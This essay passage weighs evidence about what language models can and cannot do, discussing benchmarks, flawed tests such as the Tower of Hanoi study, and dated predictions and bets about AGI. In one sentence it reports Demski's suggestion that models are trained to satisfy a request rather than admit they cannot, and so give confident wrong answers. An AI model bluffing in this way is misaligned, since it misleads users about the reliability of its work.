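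How much this matters depends on which claim we want to test. The October results refute the claim that no computer program could make an original contribution to mathematics, because every part of the system is a program. They also refute the claim that a system with a language model at its core couldn't make one. They count against the same claim about transformers only if the model is a transformer, which is likely but unconfirmed. They don't show what training on next-token prediction alone can achieve.

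Models with public weights narrow the gap a little, because anyone can inspect their layers. DeepSeekMath-V2, a transformer that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, wrote proofs in ordinary language that earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The problems were already public by then, so they may have been in its training data, and an olympiad problem is far easier than the Unique Games Conjecture. Still, it shows that attention and feed-forward layers, with reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought, are enough for proofs that most mathematics students couldn't find. Nobody outside the companies can say whether getting from there to the October results needed a different architecture or just more of the same.

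### Where the systems fall short

The same systems fail at a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard 41.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

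OpenAI keeps a similar record for its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human intervention, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

| Measure | Earlier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November) |
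| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October) |

Success rates vary widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. It's odd that GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath but still disappoints four clients out of five. Part of the reason may be that clients' briefs, unlike mathematics problems, leave out much of the information needed to do the work. A freelancer may also have to use specialized software or notice that a video looks wrong.

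These figures may also understate what the agents can do. A task counts as a success for OpenAI's agents only if nobody has to step in, but many human researchers would also sometimes need help with a four-hour task. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

The results by length of task allow a rough test of the argument that errors must multiply. If an agent ran a constant risk of failure for every hour of work, then doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. Taking three and six hours as typical of the two groups, we would expect

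$$0.23^2\approx 5\%\ \text{in March}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.46^2\approx 21\%\ \text{in October}$$

on the longer tasks. The agents actually managed 13% and 35%. So longer tasks do fail more often, but not nearly as much more as the formula implies. The groups contain different tasks, which may account for some of this, but repair of errors along the way is the obvious explanation.

Cost also limits what these systems can do in practice. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Few employers could pay that much, even for excellent work.

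### Learning on the job

These results test lasting learning from experience less than any other ability. A benchmark normally starts each task afresh, so it can show that an agent is good on its first day but not whether it learns from one task to the next. Employers usually care more about how an employee works by the third month, when they know which tests are unreliable and whom to ask about the billing system, and remember what they've been told.

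The latest version of ARC-AGI comes closer to testing this. François Chollet designed the original benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new skill from very little experience. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When the second version came out in March 2025, the best systems scored in the low single digits. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 80%.

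ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win, then apply this to later, harder levels. At release, people could finish every game, while leading models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out months later, so these scores don't measure their performance. The score also depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that learns slowly can score nearly as low as one that doesn't learn at all. The games last only minutes or hours, so they don't test the months of learning that a job takes.

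OpenAI still gives people the parts of its research that depend most on accumulated judgment. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This could be because the agents lack something a senior researcher has learned on the job, or because OpenAI doesn't want to give up control over its research. We can't determine which from the division of labor alone.

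METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### When the test causes the failure

A failure can mislead as easily as a success. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before they answer. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least

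$$2^n-1$$

moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero on harder ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Many readers took these results as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

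Critics soon found problems with the test. The models had to write out every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. At around ten tokens a move, 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have passed with 13 or more discs, however well it understood the puzzle. In another puzzle, the models had to ferry pairs of people across a river in a boat that held three. This has no solution with six or more pairs, but the Apple team counted the models' failure to solve those cases as a failure of reasoning.

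Alex Lawsen made both points in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed a Claude model as its first author. When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they did very well. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His test is also limited evidence, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model can recall it without being able to carry out its steps.

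The output limit doesn't explain all the failures. The models had already failed by ten discs on the Tower of Hanoi, a solution that takes only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always write the 31 moves for five discs but failed a river puzzle that takes 11. The Apple team thought this might be because few examples of the river puzzle appear online. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments with a fairer setup. When the team used only river puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

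The format accounts for the failures on the river puzzles and the tallest towers, and a real weakness in carrying out long procedures accounts for much of the rest. Particular models showed that weakness when working alone. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model saw only the current position and chose one move. The surrounding program called the model several times for each move, discarded badly formed answers, and accepted a move once it led by enough votes. If voting cuts the error rate from one in a thousand moves to one in a hundred million, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from practically zero to about 99%.

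The researchers put the strategy in the prompt and divided up the work themselves, so the model didn't have to plan anything. But the Apple team also gave its models the procedure, and those models still failed with far fewer discs.

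## What would count as sufficient evidence

After the Tower of Hanoi experiments, some readers concluded that language models can't reason, while others concluded that the test was bad. Disputes like this are easier to settle if people agree beforehand on how much evidence is enough. The amount needed depends on whether the claim is about what a model could do with some choice of weights, what training produces, or what a working system does.

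| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some setting of the weights performs the computation | Weights that do it, whether an engineer chose them or training found them | A theorem whose assumptions fit real networks |
| Training finds such weights | One run on realistic data that also succeeds on new cases | An account of why training misses them that holds for other data and methods |
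| A working system has the ability at a tolerable cost | Repeated success on representative tasks, with the cost reported | Repeated failure under fair conditions, for that system only |

### Impossible, or not yet

One working example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, so transformers can learn to do this, even if many others have failed. But if the claim is about the network alone, a system that multiplies by running Python doesn't refute it.

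Establishing impossibility takes much more evidence. The theorems are sound, but their assumptions often don't fit the claims people use them to support. The Ingenia Theorem covers patterns that have nothing to do with people, and the limit that Qiao and colleagues proved may not matter until a text has about as many tokens as the universe has atoms.

The alternative to a theorem is good evidence that the ability requires a certain process and that the network can neither perform that process nor learn to. Zahavy makes this kind of argument when he says that generative AI lacks a mechanism for proposing new explanations, but his evidence is about Einstein rather than transformers.

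Failures are much easier to collect, but they support weaker conclusions. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ independent problems, it fails all of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n,\qquad\text{which is about 5\% when } p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model fails 300 problems of one kind in a row, that is good evidence that it solves fewer than 1% of such problems. But we can't infer from this what the next model will do, or what the same model would do with more time.

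A score near zero may also hide steady progress. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that some sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. Someone who saw only the final scores would mistake steady improvement for a long period of no progress followed by a breakthrough.

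Repeated failure therefore supports only the conclusion that transformers can't do something yet, until somebody has ruled out other explanations, such as too little data, a small model or a strict scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these do well on unfamiliar problems, causal inference and long tasks, that would support the view that current architectures are sufficient, whereas continued unreliability despite the extra computation would count against it. But nobody has a general test for distinguishing real generalization from sophisticated interpolation. Gray distinguished them for one small problem by proving that interpolation would give the wrong answer.

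### What Marcus inferred from GPT's mistakes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, drew a much stronger conclusion from GPT-2's failures. He called the model a monumental experiment in John Locke's theory that the mind begins as a blank slate, and said that the experiment had so far failed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed in 2022, pointing out that GPT-3, with about 100 billion parameters, did better on Marcus's questions than GPT-2, with about one billion. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion, by an estimate that Alexander calls irresponsible. He argued that if a network 1,000 times smaller than the brain reasons better than one 100,000 times smaller, that is hardly evidence that a network of the brain's size would fail.

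Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but he attributed this to more data about how people use words. He thinks these systems lack a cognitive model of the world, and he saw no sign that they had acquired one. Alexander doubts that people have such a model in a pure form either. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Her mistakes are not a reason to think that she was missing part of her brain.

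Alexander is right that the failures didn't show what Marcus claimed. Alexander didn't claim to have shown the opposite, and put his confidence in his own theory of the brain at close to 50%. Lists of right and wrong answers are a poor way to settle whether a network has a model of the world. Looking inside the network works better, as it did for Othello-GPT.

Marcus also offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and the computer scientist Ernest Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, so finding those failures wouldn't help us choose between their views.

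### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. For example, tired people make grammatical mistakes even though they still know the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. A machine may fail because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested, so a fair comparison should put similar limits on both.

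The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes in judging whether a model has an ability. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, even when something else caused it, such as the limit on output length in the Tower of Hanoi test. The other is to dismiss a success because the machine's method isn't a human one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its final digit, though schools don't teach addition that way.

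People can be hard to test for the same reason. Alexander recounts the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what color the bears there are. The man replied that he had only seen black bears and didn't speak about things he hadn't seen. He would score zero on this question. But he also said he could believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, which is a sensible way to reason about testimony. He may have been unable to draw Luria's conclusion, or he may have thought it foolish to answer on the basis of words alone.

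Anyone can excuse any failure as a problem of performance, so the excuse is worth taking seriously only if its defender identifies the obstacle, removes it and finds that the machine then succeeds. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this for the river-crossing puzzles by using only puzzles that have a solution.

### Tests that mislead

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. If a student wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, we can safely assume that she can read a clock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, while the best model on a test of analog clocks read only 50.1% of them correctly. Test questions can also be faulty. A review cited in the report found that 2% to 42% of questions were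 invalid, depending on the benchmark.

A test can also make a machine look better than it is. A transformer trained on the learning history of a game-playing agent may improve faster than the agent did, which looks like skill at learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) compares this to watching a friend spend an hour and 20 attempts working out how to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself in five minutes on your second attempt. You were faster because you had learned how to beat this boss by watching, not because you had learned how to learn games.

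A test could also make language models look less capable than they are. The writer Robin Sloan asked talkie, a language model trained on text from before 1931, whether there might be a correspondence between electric circuits and the logic of George Boole. Its answer was that there was none. Claude Shannon worked out this correspondence in the 1930s, and digital computers depend on it. Sloan says the test isn't fair, since talkie has had no training in reasoning at length. Its wrong answer therefore doesn't show that language models can't find connections that nobody has written about. A "yes" wouldn't have shown much either, because the question already contains the idea.

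### The dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, centers on how far to extrapolate from successful tests. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, and took Demski's figure for AGI by then to be 60%. Both figures refer to a system far beyond existing models, though Demski calls today's models AGI because they are fairly general. He uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that does almost everything better than people.

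Demski rated GPT-1's writing in 2018 at roughly elementary-school level and GPT-4's in 2023 at undergraduate level, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because humans wrote most of the training data. Demski accepted that this data sets a limit but pointed out that developers had since raised that limit twice. Training on human feedback lets a model learn from people's ability to recognize good answers, which can exceed their ability to write them. Training on problems with checkable answers depends less on human judgment.

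Benson-Tilsen argued that models were succeeding at more and more tasks but doing badly on truly novel ones, and Demski agreed at the time. Anyone who expects success on novel tasks soon is assuming that the trend will extend to them, and Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies that assumption. He thinks that a strong mind depends on several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that there is little evidence that engineers have found most of them. When a model does something impressive, we should partly conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had thought.

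He wants to see a machine that gains ideas "originarily", by arriving at them itself instead of copying them. The ideas don't have to be new to the world. He says a child mostly works out what a chair is and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model gets the concept from human text. The model also can't easily copy the process of discovery, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out nearly all the false starts.

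Demski answered that models already do a little of this. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen said that this only attaches a name to mental elements the model already has, and that naming them isn't the important part.

By Benson-Tilsen's definition, however, any idea that is new to the world must be originary, because there was nobody to copy it from. If the code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is as new as Moshkovitz thought, a machine has gained at least one idea this way. Benson-Tilsen could still say that one idea is far fewer than a child gains this way in a day, but that would be a claim about how often it happens, which is easier to test than whether it can happen.

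Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two, put the objection differently. People who worry about AI safety often complain that optimists treat it like whack-a-mole, fixing each problem that someone names, when the first one they miss could kill everyone. Mateusz thought Demski was treating the defects of language models the same way. He argued that because Benson-Tilsen or someone else could always name another defect, Demski should expect some that nobody has noticed yet, and would need a systematic understanding of intelligence to be confident of fixing them all.

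Demski gave two replies. First, researchers who are trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like, because they can try again. Second, they don't have to fix everything themselves. They only need models good enough at AI research to speed up the rest of the work, and those models can then take it over.

The reply about retries is a good answer to Mateusz, but it gives no reason to expect success by 2030 rather than 2060. Demski's timeline depends much more on the models speeding up research than on retries. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the models would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because it requires the kind of idea that most scientists never have. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is some evidence for Demski's view, but many small improvements could also lower the loss without any great ideas.

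### Predictions made in advance

Both sides in such an argument can go on explaining the same evidence indefinitely. A prediction with a date is harder to explain away. Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning satisfies

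$$2{,}000\,p=20{,}000\,(1-p),\qquad p=\tfrac{10}{11}\approx 91\%.$$

The bet's terms deal with several of the problems above. A panel of judges will decide, each task may use about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work, and a system doesn't fail merely because nobody tried. But Marcus and Brundage themselves describe only four of the tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults. Most people would therefore lose this bet, so a machine that also lost it could still be generally intelligent. They say only that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

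Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He himself scored this as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, along with 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025. He also predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Alexander made five predictions in 2022, with a probability for each:

- By 2030, a language model will be significantly better than the best of 2022, as Marcus himself will admit (97%).
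- By 2030, a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old at such questions (66%).
- When most people agree that AGI exists, it will descend from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3 (90%).
- It will also get there without a major shift toward the symbolic methods that Marcus favors (66%).
- It will need no further major shift at all, beyond additions such as sensors and longer inputs (40%).

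The prediction of a better model has come true in substance. The one about embarrassing errors probably has too, but someone would have to test a model against ten-year-olds to be sure. The other three can't be judged until people agree about AGI, and the one about symbolic methods could remain disputed even then. Marcus describes neurosymbolic AI as a hybrid of neural networks and classical approaches. He could count a language model working with the proof checker Lean as such a hybrid, while Alexander could say that Lean is just a tool.

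People who expected rapid progress have also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came nine months after his deadline, so it would have been a bigger mistake to conclude from his error that language models couldn't solve such a problem.

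| Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Met | Marcus: a day with GPT-4 would turn up many failures of reasoning, as Alexander also expected |
| Met | Marcus: no system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 |
| Met | Alexander: a significantly better language model by 2030 |
| Failed | Musk: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 |
| Failed | McLau: a Millennium Prize problem solved in 2025 |
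| Not yet due | Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 |
| Not yet tested | Byrnes: a model that never trained on linear algebra can't master it from textbooks |
| Too vague to score | Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen: language models won't produce new, useful concepts as people do |

The prediction about new concepts matters most for the argument about missing abilities and is the hardest to score. Byrnes says that no closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. When a reader objected that a recent system looked promising, he answered "Time will tell!" Neither said what would count as a new concept. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) also raises the question of whether humans are good at inventing concepts or mainly at combining known ones.

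Benson-Tilsen once said he would be surprised if a model that had never encountered angular momentum could answer questions about it after a few examples. When a reader pressed him, he withdrew the example as underspecified. Physicists worked on angular momentum long before they had the vector notation textbooks now use, so it isn't clear what one would have to delete from the training data. He has also pointed out that a short script can print thousands of new definitions, a few of which might be useful, so a single new concept wouldn't impress him much. He would take it as a serious sign if a model produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often.

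That could become a real test if people agreed on the field, the judges and the deadline. Before OpenAI's October results, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought the company's model was well short of this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes him as saying the model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting conjectures. The new code for the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate since then. If mathematicians are using it for other problems in a few years, it will be hard to deny that it is a useful concept.

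*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a good model of how to write such tests. In each of five areas, it names an easier task that AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If the probabilities are right, we should expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten successes would mean that the probabilities were too low, and none would mean that they were too high.

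### Bakshi's five predictions

Bakshi derives his five predictions from the idea that progress on one requirement of general intelligence doesn't carry over to others. He also states what result would refute each prediction.

| Bakshi's prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Progress in grounding symbols won't carry over to causal reasoning | A correlation above 0.7 between the two scores, across at least ten families of leading models within a year |
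| Passing on culture and taking part in institutions will vary together more than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning is just as strongly correlated with passing on culture, in at least ten comparisons |
| No single architectural advance will bring proportional gains in embodied and abstract tasks within one generation of models | One model gains on both, within a factor of two, using the same weights and no special training |
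| Training that gives agents reasons to cooperate honestly will improve their coordination | No significant advantage over ordinary training with human feedback in at least five evaluations |
| Single innovations that claim to meet several requirements will fail to do so | One innovation brings significant gains on three requirements at two or more levels, and two independent groups review the result |

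Bakshi doesn't report a test of any of these predictions. The results on simulated robots bear on the one about embodied tasks, since a general-purpose language model controlled a humanoid with some success. But refuting him would require comparing the gains on both kinds of task from one model to the next.

These are much better than predictions with no threshold, but some of the thresholds wouldn't test the theory. Models that are better overall tend to do better at everything. If overall quality accounts for 80% of the variation in both grounding and causal reasoning, and the rest is independent, the correlation between them will be about 0.8. Bakshi's first prediction would then fail even if learning to ground symbols did nothing for causal reasoning. Once every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the correlation falls and the prediction can succeed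 even if the theory is wrong. Bakshi recognizes part of the problem and warns that shared training data and ancestry can distort such comparisons.

His proxies for the abilities are also doubtful. He proposes to measure the ability to pass on culture by how well a model generalizes to new areas from a few examples, but a model could excel at that without ever teaching anyone.

### When a critic may change the test

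Bakshi sees support for his theory in the history of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first version using an enormous amount of computation. The organizers then released a second version, designed to defeat brute-force search, on which similar models scored from single digits to about 20%. Bakshi took this to show that high scores on one test don't carry over to the next. But models soon did well on the second version too, and the organizers released a third.

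Chollet and his colleagues had a good reason to make a second version of ARC-AGI. Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills in 2019, years before o3 passed the first version by using a lot of computation. The new puzzles also remained easy for people. The change followed from a standard published in advance, so it did not move the goalposts. But it would be wrong to cite low scores on each new version as evidence that models can't learn, and then to treat a high score as evidence only that the puzzles were too easy.

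Sometimes a pass does show that the test was bad. As Alexander recounts, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred to write poetry. Deep Blue later beat a grandmaster but couldn't even play checkers. Chess didn't require general intelligence after all, so it was reasonable to stop using it as a test.

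But anyone who gives up a test in this way has to give up its earlier results too. Suppose that a critic thinks a system with the ability would pass 90% of the time and a system without it 5% of the time. Then a pass is 18 times as likely from a system with the ability, and a failure is 9.5 times as likely from a system without it:

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18,\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.10}=9.5$$

After a model passes, the critic decides that systems without the ability would pass 80% of the time. The ratios become

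$$\frac{0.90}{0.80}\approx1.1,\qquad \frac{0.20}{0.10}=2$$

The pass is now almost no evidence of the ability, and the failures that the critic used to cite are now much weaker evidence against it. A critic who dismisses the pass but still cites those failures is using two different estimates of how informative the same test is.

The belief that scaling or better training will fix everything can be as hard to test as the belief that nothing will. Demski reported that language models discussed textbook category theory with him very well, then made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly new. He suggested that the cause might be the models' size, their training methods, or an alignment problem, because developers train models to satisfy a request rather than admit that they can't. These explanations are all plausible, but if every failure is explained this way, none counts against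 the approach. To make his explanations testable, Demski would have to say which remedy should work and how soon.

Believers can also retreat to a narrower version of their claim. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, considers whether a few companies still control the best AI. On a narrow reading they do, because the best models are still proprietary. The scorecard uses a broader reading because the essay's policy proposals depend on it. Critics' claims should likewise be read as broadly as their conclusions require. If "transformers can't form concepts" is supposed to show that transformers will never be generally intelligent, it isn't enough for the claim to be true of one small model with a short time limit.

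Some predictions are clear enough but concern things that companies keep secret. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5. This estimate is extremely uncertain because companies disclose so little.

Demski did eventually say what would count against him. Spending on computing clusters can't keep growing at its recent pace beyond about 2030 unless something extreme happens, so if nothing dramatic has happened by then, he would take it as at least some evidence against deep learning. We can work out roughly how much. If we use 4% for Benson-Tilsen and 60% for Demski, the two possible outcomes favor one of them by

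$$\frac{0.96}{0.40}=2.4\ \text{if there is no AGI by 2030},\qquad \frac{0.60}{0.04}=15\ \text{if there is.}$$

The arrival of AGI would be strong evidence for Demski's view, but its absence would be fairly weak evidence for Benson-Tilsen's. If AGI didn't arrive, someone who started out undecided between the two views would give Benson-Tilsen's a probability of about 71%.
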